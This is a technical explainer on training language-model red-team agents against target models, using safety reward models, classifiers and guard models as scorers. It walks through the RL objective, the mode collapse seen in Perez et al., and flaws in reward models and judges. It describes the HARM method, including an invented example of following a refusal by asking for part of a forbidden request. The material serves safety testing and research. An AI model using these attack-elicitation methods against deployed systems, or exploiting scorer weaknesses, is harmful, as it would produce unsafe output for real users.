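# Training a red-team agent for each target model with a safety reward model

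## How one language model is trained to question another

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone hostile does. With language models, it means searching for questions that draw harmful answers, such as insults, help with a crime or somebody's private data. At first people did this by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 American crowdworkers to make the AI company Anthropic's models misbehave. About 50 workers produced about 80% of the attempts, so even a large team mostly tests the ideas of a few dozen people.

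In the same year, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a second language model to write the questions. Their method has three parts. The red-team agent is the language model that writes the questions, the target model, or target, is the system under test that answers them, and the scorer reads each answer and returns a number. The scorer can be a fixed rule, a classifier that detects harmful text, another language model acting as judge, or a safety reward model, which is trained on many safety judgements to give a conversation and its answer a single number.

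### One round of training

In each round, the red-team agent receives a short prompt and writes a question, which the target model answers. The safety reward model rates the answer. A training step then updates the agent's weights, but not the target's, to make questions like those that drew unsafe answers more probable. After many rounds, the agent writes such questions far more often than at the start.

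*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version, which the Commonwealth Bank of Australia runs against the safety filters around its financial-services models. Each round has four goals, and the agent writes twelve attacks for each, for a total of 48. The program sends every attack to the target, scores the reply, and discards near-duplicates and failed measurements. It then compares each attack's reward with the average for the same goal, and the training step favours those that scored above it. If all twelve attacks earned nearly the same reward, the program drops the group because it gives the agent nothing to learn from. The reported runs last 50 rounds, so each uses at most 2,400 attacks.

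### The objective and its symbols

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write out the objective that most of this work shares. In terms of a safety score it is:

maximise over π: E[ −s(x, y) − β · KL( π(·|z) ‖ π_ref(·|z) ) ], with z ~ D, x ~ π(·|z), y ~ p(·|x)

- z is the text that prompts the agent to write, and D is the collection it comes from. In one of the experiments of Hong and colleagues, z is the opening of a film review.
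- π is the agent. Given z, it assigns a probability to every possible question, and x is the question it happens to draw.
- p is the target and y its answer to x. The target also samples its words, so one question can draw a safe answer today and an unsafe one tomorrow.
- s(x, y) is the safety score of answer y to question x. A higher score means a safer answer, and the agent's reward is the negative, −s(x, y).
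- E is the average over all these random draws.
- π_ref is the reference model, normally the model that the agent started as.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the agent has moved from that reference. It is the average, over the questions the agent writes, of log(π(x|z) / π_ref(x|z)), and it is zero if nothing has changed.
- β is the price of moving away. The whole term, β times the divergence, is the KL penalty.

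Suppose the starting model would write a question once in 10,000 tries and the trained agent writes it once in ten. The natural logarithm of that thousandfold increase is about 6.9, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.69. Writing the question that often is optimal for the agent only if the question's reward is 0.69 higher than that of a question whose frequency has not changed.

Hong and colleagues give the usual reason for the penalty, which is to keep the questions close to natural language. Without it, an agent may drift into gibberish that scores well. Perez and colleagues wanted the penalty mainly to stop the agent from settling on a single question with a high reward. *CrossGuard* (2025) still gives the formula in the same form, but *Red-Bandit* (2025) leaves the penalty out to save computation.

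Papers differ on whether a high score means a harmful answer or a safe one, so their results are easy to misread. The classifier of Perez and colleagues gives the probability r(x, y) that an answer is offensive. The scores in Hong and colleagues and in *Active Attacks* (2025) also rise with harm. The harmlessness score of Ganguli and colleagues falls as harm rises, and so does the safety score that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) train their agent to lower in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*. Liu and colleagues use a compliance score c between 0 and 1, where a low score means that the attack worked, and reward the agent with 1 − c.

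Negating a probability of harm r turns it into a safety score s. Perez and colleagues instead used −log(1 − r) as the reward, which makes s the logarithm of the probability that the answer is inoffensive. An answer that the classifier rates at 0.5 gives a reward of 0.69 and one rated at 0.99 gives 4.6, so the agent gains most from answers that the classifier is nearly certain are offensive.

### Why the agent comes to fit its target

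The objective has an exact solution, as *Active Attacks* notes, and the solution shows where the target comes in. Write s̄(x) for the average safety score of the target's answers to question x. The best possible agent is then:

π*(x|z) ∝ π_ref(x|z) · exp( −s̄(x) / β )

The best agent's probability of asking a question is the reference model's probability for that question, multiplied by a factor that grows as the target's answers to it get less safe, then rescaled so that the probabilities for all questions add up to one. The target appears only in s̄. If a developer swaps in another target, s̄ changes for every question on which the two models behave differently, and the best agent changes with it. A fixed list of test questions stays the same for every model, regardless of how the model answered before.

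The same formula limits how much we should expect agents trained against different targets to differ. If two targets answer a question equally badly, the formula gives that question the same factor for both, though how often each best agent asks it also depends on how its target answers all the other questions. The objective does not reward an agent for finding faults that other models lack. Perez and colleagues pointed out that adversarial inputs often transfer from one model to another. Real training also only approximates the formula's solution, because the agent learns s̄ only for the questions it tries.

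There is some recent evidence that a red-team agent becomes fitted to the model it trains against. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an agent that OpenAI trained at very large scale, mostly to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads while it works. When they trained an agent against one unchanging target, it improved mainly against that target and did worse on others, though they give no numbers for this result. In a second experiment, they trained one agent against nine frozen targets and replayed each successful attack on the other eight, where it did not always work. However, GPT-Red can query its target several times before it submits an attack, so some of this tailoring may happen during the attempt rather than come from what the agent learned about that target in training.

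None of this requires the target's weights. Each training step changes the agent using the gradient of the expected reward, which equals the average of the reward multiplied by the gradient of log π(x|z). The gradient of log π(x|z) depends only on the agent, and the target affects the reward only through the text of its answers. Perez and colleagues therefore assumed that they could inspect neither the target nor the scorer. In Liu and colleagues' system, the training program receives a finished batch of scored attacks and never contacts the target. GPT-Red also works through a limited number of queries, although OpenAI often gives it the probabilities that the target assigned to its words as well as the answers themselves. The method does need a great many answers, because every new question requires a new reply from the target.

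### The first experiment, in 2022

Perez and colleagues, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, tested the idea on a chatbot built from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. A hand-written prompt before each conversation made Gopher act as a polite assistant. The red-team agent was also Gopher, but with a different prompt. For the scorer, they fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter version of the model on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, a collection of conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. The scorer estimated the probability that a reply was offensive.

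At first, Gopher was given no extra training. It continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone until it had produced half a million different ones. The chatbot's replies were offensive 3.7% of the time, which gave 18,444 failures without anyone writing questions by hand. Most of the questions were small talk about work, family and hobbies.

They then tried three ways of raising the attack success rate, the share of questions whose answers the scorer classified as offensive. First, they put five earlier questions into the agent's prompt as examples, favoring those that had worked. Second, they fine-tuned the agent on the successful questions. Third, they trained the fine-tuned agent further with reinforcement learning, using the scorer's output as the reward. They weighted the KL penalty by a number α and the reward part of the training loss by 1 − α, and ran this training at three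 values of α. The table gives the attack success rate next to Self-BLEU, which measures how much the wording of the questions overlaps and is higher when the questions are less varied.

| Source of the questions | Attack success rate | Self-BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained agent | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| Examples in the prompt | 7.7% | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning on successful questions | 8.7% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 |
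| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 |
| Human adversaries (Bot-Adversarial Dialogue) | 11.7% | 48.5 |

The 42.3% is the figure that people remember, and it needs the last column beside it. With the weakest penalty, 78% of the agent's questions contained the word "invisible". The agent had found that the chatbot answered badly when someone asked what it would do if nobody could see it, and it went on asking. This is mode collapse, the agent's settling on one or a few patterns that pay. The exact solution above predicts it, because as β shrinks nearly all the probability moves to the questions with the lowest s̄. A developer who reads a thousand such questions learns about one weakness, very thoroughly. At α = 0.4 the questions were about as varied as those of the human adversaries and slightly more successful. That is a real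 gain over fine-tuning, but a much smaller one than the headline suggests. (Hong and colleagues confirmed that a heavier penalty brings variety back only at a large cost in success, and other remedies came later.)

Training does not guarantee a large gain. *No Offense Taken (2023)* repeated the experiment with a small agent built on GPT-2 Large. Before training, the agent's questions drew offensive replies 1.67% of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to 3.71%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to only 4.15%.

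Perez and colleagues found things that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases in the chatbot's replies that most often went with an offensive verdict, 37 appeared nowhere in the human-written dataset.

Every success rate in the table is based on the classifier's labels, and the same classifier supplied the reward for the agents trained by reinforcement learning. It was 84.5% accurate on its test data. Perez and colleagues wrote that classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate or biased, and that if one raises many false alarms, its output is only a list of candidates for other classifiers or people to check. False alarms matter a great deal at success rates as low as 3.7%, where wrongly flagging one harmless reply in fifty would account for about half of the flagged replies. Perez and colleagues considered missed harms even worse, because a type of failure that the classifier cannot detect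 never appears in the results. Lowering the threshold for calling a reply harmful catches more of these failures but also raises more false alarms.

The classifier was also biased by the order of speakers. It flagged 3.5 times as many of the agent's questions as of the chatbot's replies. The human provocateur always spoke first in the training data, so the classifier had learned that the first speaker is usually the offensive one. Putting "Hello" before each question, so that the question was no longer the first turn, removed the effect. This kind of error only distorts a statistic when it affects the scoring of questions, but in the scoring of answers it would enter s̄, and the agent would train towards it just as it trains towards a real weakness of the target.

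In 2024, Zhang and colleagues adapted the design to use a safety reward model as the scorer and conversations of several turns instead of single questions. Their system, HARM, starts with the same questions for every target, then rewards the agent based on the scores of one particular target's answers. They write that this allows the agent to be "more specifically tailored to each target LLM". That accurately describes the training objective, but the objective alone can't show that the trained agents are tailored to their targets. To show that, an agent trained on one target should draw more unsafe answers from it than an equally well-trained agent that learned on another, and a scorer that wasn't used in training should agree that the answers are unsafe.

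## The safety reward model that supplies the score

HARM's safety reward model was trained on comparisons. Each training example is a question with two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as safer. The examples don't include scores, so training only has to make the model score the safer answer above the other one. This is a problem when the agent using the scores also picks the questions.

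### From comparisons to a number

A safety reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs the safety score s(x, y) instead of a probability for each possible next word. For each pair of answers, training tries to lower this loss:

−log σ( s(x, y_safe) − s(x, y_unsafe) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), which turns any difference d into a number between 0 and 1. The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which treats σ(d) as the probability that a judge prefers the first of two items. The loss is low when the scores give the judges' actual choices a high probability. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. It adds that the Bradley–Terry model is useful because it gives a simple loss, but that it doesn't capture every reason people prefer one answer to another.

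Suppose an untrained model scores the safer answer at 1 and the less safe one at 2. The difference d is −1, σ(−1) is 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Training raises the first score and lowers the second. When they reach 3 and 1, d is 2, σ(2) is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score has magnitude 1 − σ(d), so it drops from 0.73 to 0.12. Training therefore has the most effect on pairs that the model orders wrongly and little effect on pairs that it already separates well.

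### HARM's reward model

Zhang and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, and trained it on 113,593 pairs from three sources.

| Source | Pairs | Form | Who judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University | 51,166 | Single questions | Crowdworkers |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data | 42,393 | Conversations of several turns | Crowdworkers |
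| Answers by six open models to HARM's own questions | 20,034 | Single questions | GPT-3.5 |

Zhang and colleagues made the last set themselves, because reward models do better on material that resembles their training data. Six open models answered 24,250 of HARM's test questions, GPT-3.5 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the pairs of answers whose ratings were at least three points apart. They read some of the ratings and mostly agreed with them, but they don't report how often. The six models include the three that the red-team agent later trained against, so the reward model's training data included answers from the agent's future targets.

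Zhang and colleagues discarded most of the more than 300,000 pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF. In many pairs, both answers are safe or both are unsafe, and one is merely better than the other. When they added these pairs, the reward model became less accurate on their own test set. They read some of the pairs and found that the two answers hardly differed in safety, so the labels were probably mostly noise.

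This was reasonable, but it has a drawback for red teaming. Once an agent is well trained, several of its candidate questions will draw unsafe answers, and the scorer has to pick out the worst answer. The discarded pairs were noisy examples of that comparison. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) instead adds training examples ordered by how severely each answer breaks a rule. Most of its gain in picking the safer of two answers came from those examples, though many of the test pairs were produced by the same procedure as the training pairs.

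On Anthropic's test set of multi-turn conversations, HARM's reward model picked the safer answer 72.5% of the time. Meta's safety reward model reached 74.7% after training on roughly a million pairs that Meta had labelled in-house and never released. Zhang and colleagues call the two comparable and conclude that their model's scores are an effective indicator of safety. But Meta's *helpfulness* reward model reached 71.0%, only 1.5 points below HARM's, so scores like these are weak evidence that a reward model measures safety in particular.

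### What an error rate above a quarter does

A scorer that orders 72.5% of pairs correctly gets the other 27.5% wrong, partly because the labels are inconsistent. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) reports that its crowdworkers agreed with one another about safety only 66.5% of the time, and no model can score close to 100% against labels like that. The paper also shows that ranking two answers is harder than classifying one as safe or unsafe. Its models of harmfulness ranked 70% to 76% of pairs correctly, but classified 85% to 96% of single answers correctly.

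If the errors were random, an agent could average them out. A majority vote over 25 independent comparisons, each right 72.5% of the time, is right about 99% of the time.

Scoring errors matter more when the scores are used for selection. HARM's agent learns from whichever of several candidate questions gets the lowest score, which may reflect an unsafe answer or a scoring error. As a rough estimate, if the answers' true safety and their scores follow a joint normal distribution and the test labels are correct, a ranking accuracy of 72.5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65. If the agent draws ten candidates and keeps the one with the lowest score, that score is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, but the answer's true safety is only 1.0 standard deviations below. About a third of the apparent success is therefore scoring error.

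That figure assumes that errors fall on questions at random. A systematic error does more damage, because the agent trains towards it.

### Scores for different questions are not comparable

The ranking loss has a further weakness that the accuracy figures can't reveal. Take any function c(x) that depends on the question and not on the answer, and add it to every score:

s′(x, y) = s(x, y) + c(x)

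Both answers in a pair belong to the same question, so c(x) cancels:

s′(x, y_safe) − s′(x, y_unsafe) = s(x, y_safe) − s(x, y_unsafe)

The loss is the same for s and s′ on every pair, whatever c is. The training data determine how answers to the same question compare with each other, but not how they compare with answers to other questions.

This is a known property of the loss. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) calls the Bradley–Terry model "underdetermined" for this reason. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* states the property as a proposition and notes that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. Another textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), points out that only differences between scores matter. The property is harmless in the usual application, training an assistant, because the developer supplies the questions and the assistant chooses only the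 answers. Since c(x) is the same for every answer to a given question, it can't change which answer scores highest.

A red-team agent chooses x. What follows for the agent is a derivation from the formula and not an experimental finding. With s′ as the scorer, the agent's reward is −s(x, y) − c(x), and the best possible agent becomes:

π*(x|z) ∝ π_ref(x|z) · exp( −( s̄(x) + c(x) ) / β )

So the agent asks a question more often if the target answers it unsafely *or* if c happens to be low there. Suppose question A asks for help with a burglary and question B asks about a historical massacre. Here are the scores from two reward models, where the second is the first with c(A) = 0 and c(B) = −6:

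| Answer | First model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: a refusal | 5 | 5 |
| A: useful instructions | 1 | 1 |
| B: a sober account | 4 | −2 |
| B: praise for the killers | 0 | −6 |

Both models score the safer answer 4 points higher on each question, so the loss is 0.018 for each pair, and more data of this kind cannot distinguish the models. Suppose the target gives burglary instructions in reply to A and a sober account in reply to B. With the first model, the agent's reward is −1 for A and −4 for B, so with β at 1 the formula favours A by a factor of e³, about 20. With the second model, the reward is still −1 for A but +2 for B, so the formula favours B by the same factor. The agent trained with the second model therefore mostly asks about massacres, even though the target answers those questions well.

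In a real network, the same weights process the question and the answer, so c(x) isn't random and probably follows whatever wording in a question tends to go with low scores. If so, questions on grim topics are the most likely to have a low c(x). This is a guess, but HARM's figures show how hard it is to rule out. After Zhang and colleagues retrained an open model called Zephyr to be safer, its average score was 11.1 on one public set of harmful questions and 9.2 on another. Its answers to the second set may have been worse, or c(x) may be about two points lower there, and the scores alone can't show which.

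The flipping rate has the same problem. It is the share of conversations in which the safety score falls by at least a set amount from one turn to the next, and Zhang and colleagues pay particular attention to falls of six points or more. Each new turn adds text to x, so part of a fall may come from a change in c. The problem is probably milder when HARM's agent chooses between candidates, because they all continue the same conversation, so their values of c should be closer together than those of unrelated questions.

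### Ways to fix the level

The simplest remedy is to score a standard refusal to the same question and use the difference as the reward:

reward = s(x, refusal) − s(x, y)

Now c(x) cancels again. In the example, question A earns 5 − 1 = 4 with either reward model. If a refusal of question B scores 4.5 in the first model, it scores −1.5 in the second, and B earns 0.5 with both. The agent therefore correctly prefers A with either model.

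The remedy depends on the refusal being equally safe for every question, and it fails when the scorer overrates refusals. If the first model gave a refusal of B a score of 8, B would earn 8 − 4 = 4, and a history question with a good answer would earn as much as a request for burglary instructions. A curt refusal to somebody in distress may also deserve a low score, which would shrink the difference and hide a target's harmful reply to the same person. A developer should therefore check how the scorer rates refusals across topics before relying on the difference. Computing the difference adds little computation, because the scorer runs twice but the target still answers only once.

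The same issue affects a proof in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which trains an attacker and a defender together. The proof shows that, at equilibrium, every answer by the defender scores at least zero. It assumes that a bare refusal always scores exactly zero. The ranking loss alone gives no reason to expect this, but subtracting the refusal's score from every answer's score guarantees it.

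Work on training assistants uses a similar remedy. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) subtracts the scores of baseline answers to the same prompt, sampled from the assistant before reinforcement learning. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) writes the method as an average over M baseline answers. Averaging is worth copying because it makes the result less dependent on how the scorer treats one particular text. But for a red-team agent, the baselines have to be refusals or answers from some safer model. The target doesn't change during training, so baselines sampled from it would have the same average score as its other answers, and every question would earn zero on average.

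Another option is to train the reward model on a safe-or-unsafe label for each answer as well as the comparison, as Dai and colleagues did. In terms of a safety score s, their loss adds −log σ(s) for each answer labeled safe and −log σ(−s) for each answer labeled unsafe. They interpret this as a comparison with an imaginary answer that lies on the border between safe and unsafe and scores zero for every question. Adding c(x) now changes the loss. The second model's score of −2 for a sober account of a massacre adds 2.13 to the loss, whereas a score of +2 would add 0.13.

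The labels in PKU-SafeRLHF would have allowed HARM to do this, since Zhang and colleagues used them to sort the pairs. However, the labels determine the border between safe and unsafe answers more precisely than the scores beyond it. If every labelled answer to a question is unsafe, training can lower all of their scores further with almost no penalty, so comparisons between unsafe answers to different questions remain imprecise.

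*Helping or Herding?* has a remedy that needs no labels. It adds a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, which pulls each pair towards scores like +2 and −2. The penalty was meant to make several reward models comparable so that their scores could be combined, but it also constrains c(x). It in effect places zero halfway between the two answers. This makes sense when one answer is safe and the other unsafe, but much less when both are safe, because one of them then scores below zero. Dropping such pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, as HARM did, would have suited this method well.

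The most direct fix is to compare answers to different questions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory does not restrict comparisons to one prompt, and that comparisons across prompts can produce better labels because the two answers tend to differ more in quality. Somebody then has to decide whether a bad answer about burglary is worse than a bad answer about medicine. This may be hard, but the agent's reward depends on this judgement. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses a similar method to train an attacker. A language model compares two questions with their answers and picks a winner, partly because language models are better at choosing between two items than at giving accurate scores.

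Except for that judge, these remedies come from work on training assistants. Their effect on a red-team agent follows from the algebra, but how much they help in practice is an open question. Subtracting a refusal's score has the practical advantage of working with an existing reward model.

### Classifiers, guard models, judges and rules

A harm classifier learns its probability of harm from labels on single answers, so adding an offset c(x) that depends only on the prompt would raise its loss, whereas a ranking loss would stay the same. Scoring an answer takes one pass through the classifier, which is often a small model. Its typical error is flagging a harmless answer as harmful.

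Guard models are language models fine-tuned to check the requests sent to other models and those models' answers. They usually output a label, safe or unsafe, sometimes with a category of harm. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) timed several of them in *RealGuard*. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B took 64 milliseconds per input, while GuardReasoner-8B, which writes out its reasoning first, took 792. At those speeds, scoring the 2,400 attacks in one of the Commonwealth Bank's training runs would take about two and a half minutes with Qwen3Guard-8B and 32 minutes with GuardReasoner-8B.

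A guard's errors partly depend on what its makers count as harm. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) points out that most safety datasets contain few or no examples of malware, stolen data or exploits of known coding flaws, so guards probably detect these poorly. It also warns that an agent trained on a guard's feedback may end up eliciting only profanity, even if the guard can detect other harms.

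Padmakumar and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA built their own scorer, a language-model judge with a rubric. A large model writes a list of criteria for each attack goal, and a second model checks the target's answer against it. The agent gets the lowest of three rewards if its output contains no readable attack, a slightly higher one if the attack fails, and a high one if it works. This method can train the agent for any goal that somebody can describe, but the agent can't learn from the difference between a near miss and a flat refusal. Scoring is also slower, because the judge is a general language model that has to read a rubric. For goals that the agent had not trained on, the researchers checked the results with the detectors in garak, an open-source testing tool that was not used in training.

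Judges tend to mislabel safe answers as unsafe. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, compared a language-model judge with human annotators on 500 answers. The judge wrongly called 43 answers unsafe and missed only 3 unsafe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to harmless related material, such as why the request was dangerous or what the person could do instead. Such errors would reward a red-team agent for questions that the target had handled well.

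A fixed rule, such as a list of phrases to look for, takes almost no compute and gives a yes or a no. It works very well when the failure has an exact form, such as a planted secret appearing in the answer, but poorly when the score depends on what the answer means. *Atoxia* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), which rewards the agent with the probability that the target assigns to a given harmful answer, measured the final results in two ways. On GPT-3.5, the attack success rate was 83.7% by keyword matching and 52.9% when a GPT-4 model judged the same answers. On GPT-4o, the rates were 41.4% and 25.0%.

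| Scorer | Output | Cost per answer | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety reward model | A number with no fixed zero | One pass through a model | Scores not comparable between questions |
| Harm classifier | A probability | One pass, often through a small model | False alarms when unsafe answers are rare |
| Guard model | A label, sometimes with a category | About 30 to 800 milliseconds | Misses harms outside its training data |
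| Judge with a rubric | A verdict or a grade | A general language model reads the rubric and the answer | Counts refusals with related material as unsafe |
| Fixed rule | Yes or no | Almost none | Ignores meaning |

Recent systems often use labels instead of continuous scores. For example, Liu, Jiang and colleagues allow either a reward model or a guard as the scorer, but reduce its output to yes-or-no judgements on whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the target refused. Labels avoid meaningless differences between scores but discard the severity of an unsafe answer.

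### How accurate current scorers are

The usual measure for guard models is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe answers that the guard flags). The table gives F1 percentages for judging answers from *RealGuard* and *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which use partly overlapping collections of test sets.

| Guard model | F1 in *RealGuard* | F1 in *OpenGuardrails* | Milliseconds per input |
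| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 65.1 | 62.2 | 29 |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 64.4 | 60.3 | 62 |
| WildGuard | 77.9 | 76.8 | 74 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B, strict | 79.2 | 78.3 | 33 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 81.3 | 80.5 | 64 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 81.0 | – | 792 |
| RealGuard-8B | 81.6 | – | 57 |

Both works also promote a guard of their own, so their figures for rival models are the more trustworthy ones, and on those they agree closely. Meta's Llama Guard, which many red-teaming papers use, is well behind, and version 4 is no better than version 3. A Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters beats both. (The OpenGuardrails model itself scores 95.4 on one test set where no other guard exceeds 70.5, which calls for an independent check.)

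Qwen3Guard can count controversial cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). In *RealGuard*'s tests, loose mode was better for judging requests and strict mode was better for judging answers. A red-team agent's scorer judges answers, so strict mode is the natural choice, but it also rewards the agent for eliciting controversial answers that some developers would accept.

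A guard with an F1 of 81 can still raise mostly false alarms when unsafe answers are rare. If precision and recall are both 81% on a test where half of the answers are unsafe, the guard wrongly flags 19% of the safe ones. With the same error rates on a target that gives unsafe answers only 4% of the time, about 15% of the flagged answers would be real failures. The true share is probably higher, because ordinary small talk should cause fewer false alarms than the borderline cases in a benchmark, but a large part of the reward early in training may still come from false alarms.

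The current benchmarks for safety reward models are the safety parts of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. The training recipe has changed little since HARM. *SAFER* (2025) trains on about 102,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix and tests on RewardBench. *Reward Auditor* (2025) checks how well reward models hold up under realistic disturbances and finds nearly all of them fragile on safety. It finds far more of this fragility with RewardBench 2 than with RM-Bench. All three benchmarks compare answers to the same prompt, so a reward model could get a perfect score on them with any c(x).

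A better measure for red teaming is AUROC, the probability that a scorer rates a randomly chosen harmful conversation as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one. It compares conversations across questions, as the agent's reward does, and random guessing gives 0.5. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested two small guard models on conversations in which the risk builds up over several turns. Both scored close to a perfect 1.0 on synthetic conversations, but on conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard-0.6B stayed at 0.997 while Llama Guard 3-1B fell to 0.695. The synthetic results alone gave no reason to choose one over the other. *Defensive M2S* (2026) lists larger test sets for this kind of conversation, including SafeDialBench, which has 4,053 dialogues and seven attack strategies.

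Guards also do well on public collections of adversarial examples. *RealGuard* reports F1 scores between 88 and 94 for three recent guards on 3,095 such examples. But recognising material from known collections is easier than judging what a target writes while an attack is distorting its output. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested the harder task by running five kinds of attack on four open models with up to 32 billion parameters. It compared the verdicts of four widely used judges, including Llama Guard 3, with human labels for 6,642 of the answers. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance.

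The sample makes this result look worse than it would in ordinary use. It contains only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so it leaves out the plain refusals that any scorer gets right. But flagged answers are the ones that matter for training an agent, because they earn the reward. The study didn't test Qwen3Guard or the newer reasoning guards, which may do better. A developer can repeat the test on a small scale by running their own agent against the target and having people label a few hundred of the answers the scorer flags.

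## Training by selection in multi-turn conversation

When a chatbot refuses a request, people usually try again by rephrasing it, asking for part of it or explaining why they need it, and some models that refuse at first give in later. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained HARM's agent to hold a conversation. The agent first learns to imitate human red-teamers, then learns from its own questions that drew the least safe answers.

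### Learning the questioner's part

The human examples are the 38,961 conversations that Ganguli and colleagues published. Zhang and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the chat version of the model behind HARM's scorer, because it already converses well. They trained it on these conversations for only one epoch (one pass through the data) to avoid overfitting.

When developers train an assistant on conversations, the model reads everything, but the loss counts only the assistant's words. The user's turns are "masked". HARM masks the assistant's turns instead. If u_t is the questioner's turn t and a_t is the assistant's answer, the loss for one conversation is:

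−Σ_t log π( u_t | u_1, a_1, …, u_{t−1}, a_{t−1} )

The assistant's answers appear only to the right of the conditioning bar, so the agent uses them as context but isn't trained to write them. It can therefore follow a refusal differently from a helpful answer.

An agent trained by imitation also learns the crowdworkers' habits. Their instructions were to avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation, and most of their conversations lasted one to four turns. Zhang and colleagues do not report filtering the conversations by success, so the agent presumably also copied attempts that the workers had rated as failures.

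Most of the workers' targets were weak. Ganguli and colleagues counted 27,109 conversations (70%) with a plain language model or one guided only by examples of good behaviour. Another 7,871 (20%) were with models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Llama-2-7B-Chat was. The imitation agent has therefore learned from relatively few examples of people questioning a resistant target, which is one reason to train it further.

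### Fixed opening questions

Every conversation starts with a question from a bank of 128,766 that GPT-3.5 wrote in advance, so the agent doesn't choose the subject. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes the agent less prone to mode collapse than one that writes its questions from scratch, as Perez and colleagues' agent did.

The bank follows a taxonomy of eight broad risk categories, such as crime, privacy and misinformation, which divide into 71 axes, 274 buckets and 2,255 descriptors. The self-harm axis, for example, has buckets for physical harm, emotional harm and risky behaviours, and its descriptors include "self-neglect" and "gambling addiction". For the bias category, Zhang and colleagues used HolisticBias, an existing list of nearly 600 terms for groups of people. They then had GPT-4 write similar lists for the other seven categories.

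To produce questions, a program samples a few descriptors, adjusting the odds so that each gets a similar number of questions. It gives them to GPT-3.5 with some example questions and one of six styles to write in, such as a moral dilemma or a question with a false premise. The new questions join the pool of examples for later ones.

HARM's question bank covers subjects that other collections miss. Zhang and colleagues sorted the 148 self-harm questions in BeaverTails, a public dataset, by their own descriptors. Most fell under a few descriptors, such as suicide, and almost none were about emotional harm. HARM's bank has about 10,000 self-harm questions, spread across all the descriptors.

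Questions are balanced within each category but not across categories. The published totals average 118 questions per descriptor for unethical behaviour but only 33 for bias. The balancing also doesn't account for how serious or common a risk is, so "chronic indecision" should get about as many questions as "drug abuse".

Fixed openings guarantee varied subjects but not varied follow-up questions. An agent could answer every refusal with the same plea, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how varied the follow-ups were. *There are Levels to It* (2025), which compares several multi-turn methods, measures diversity as the average distance between numerical representations of the attacks. HARM's attacks scored 0.35 and those of X-Teaming, a later method, scored 0.72, so HARM's were much more alike.

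### Keeping the question with the worst answer

The second stage of training uses rejection sampling, also called best-of-N. At each turn after the opening:

1. The agent reads the conversation so far and writes N candidate questions.
2. The target answers each of them.
3. The safety reward model scores the answers.
4. The program records the question whose answer got the lowest score.

The conversation then presumably continues from the recorded question and its answer. Once enough conversations have finished, the agent trains on the recorded questions the same way it trained on the human ones. The scores only determine which questions the agent imitates and don't enter the loss.

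This example of a single turn uses invented scores and N = 4. The target has just refused to help someone sell a copy of a painting as an original.

| Candidate question | Target's answer | Safety score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A repeats the request | Refuses again | 9.1 |
| B asks how galleries check a painting's history | Explains it accurately | 6.3 |
| C asks for one small part of the original request | Helps, with a warning | 1.2 |
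| D changes the subject to picture frames | Gives harmless advice | 10.4 |

The program records C, and training makes the agent more likely to ask questions like C after a refusal like this one. Only the order of the scores matters, so the agent would have learned just as much from C if it had scored 6.2.

When a resistant target refuses all four questions, one refusal still gets the lowest score, and its question becomes a training example even if the difference is noise. Zhang and colleagues mention no minimum that a question had to meet to be recorded. The Commonwealth Bank's program avoids training on such noise by dropping groups of attacks that earned nearly equal rewards.

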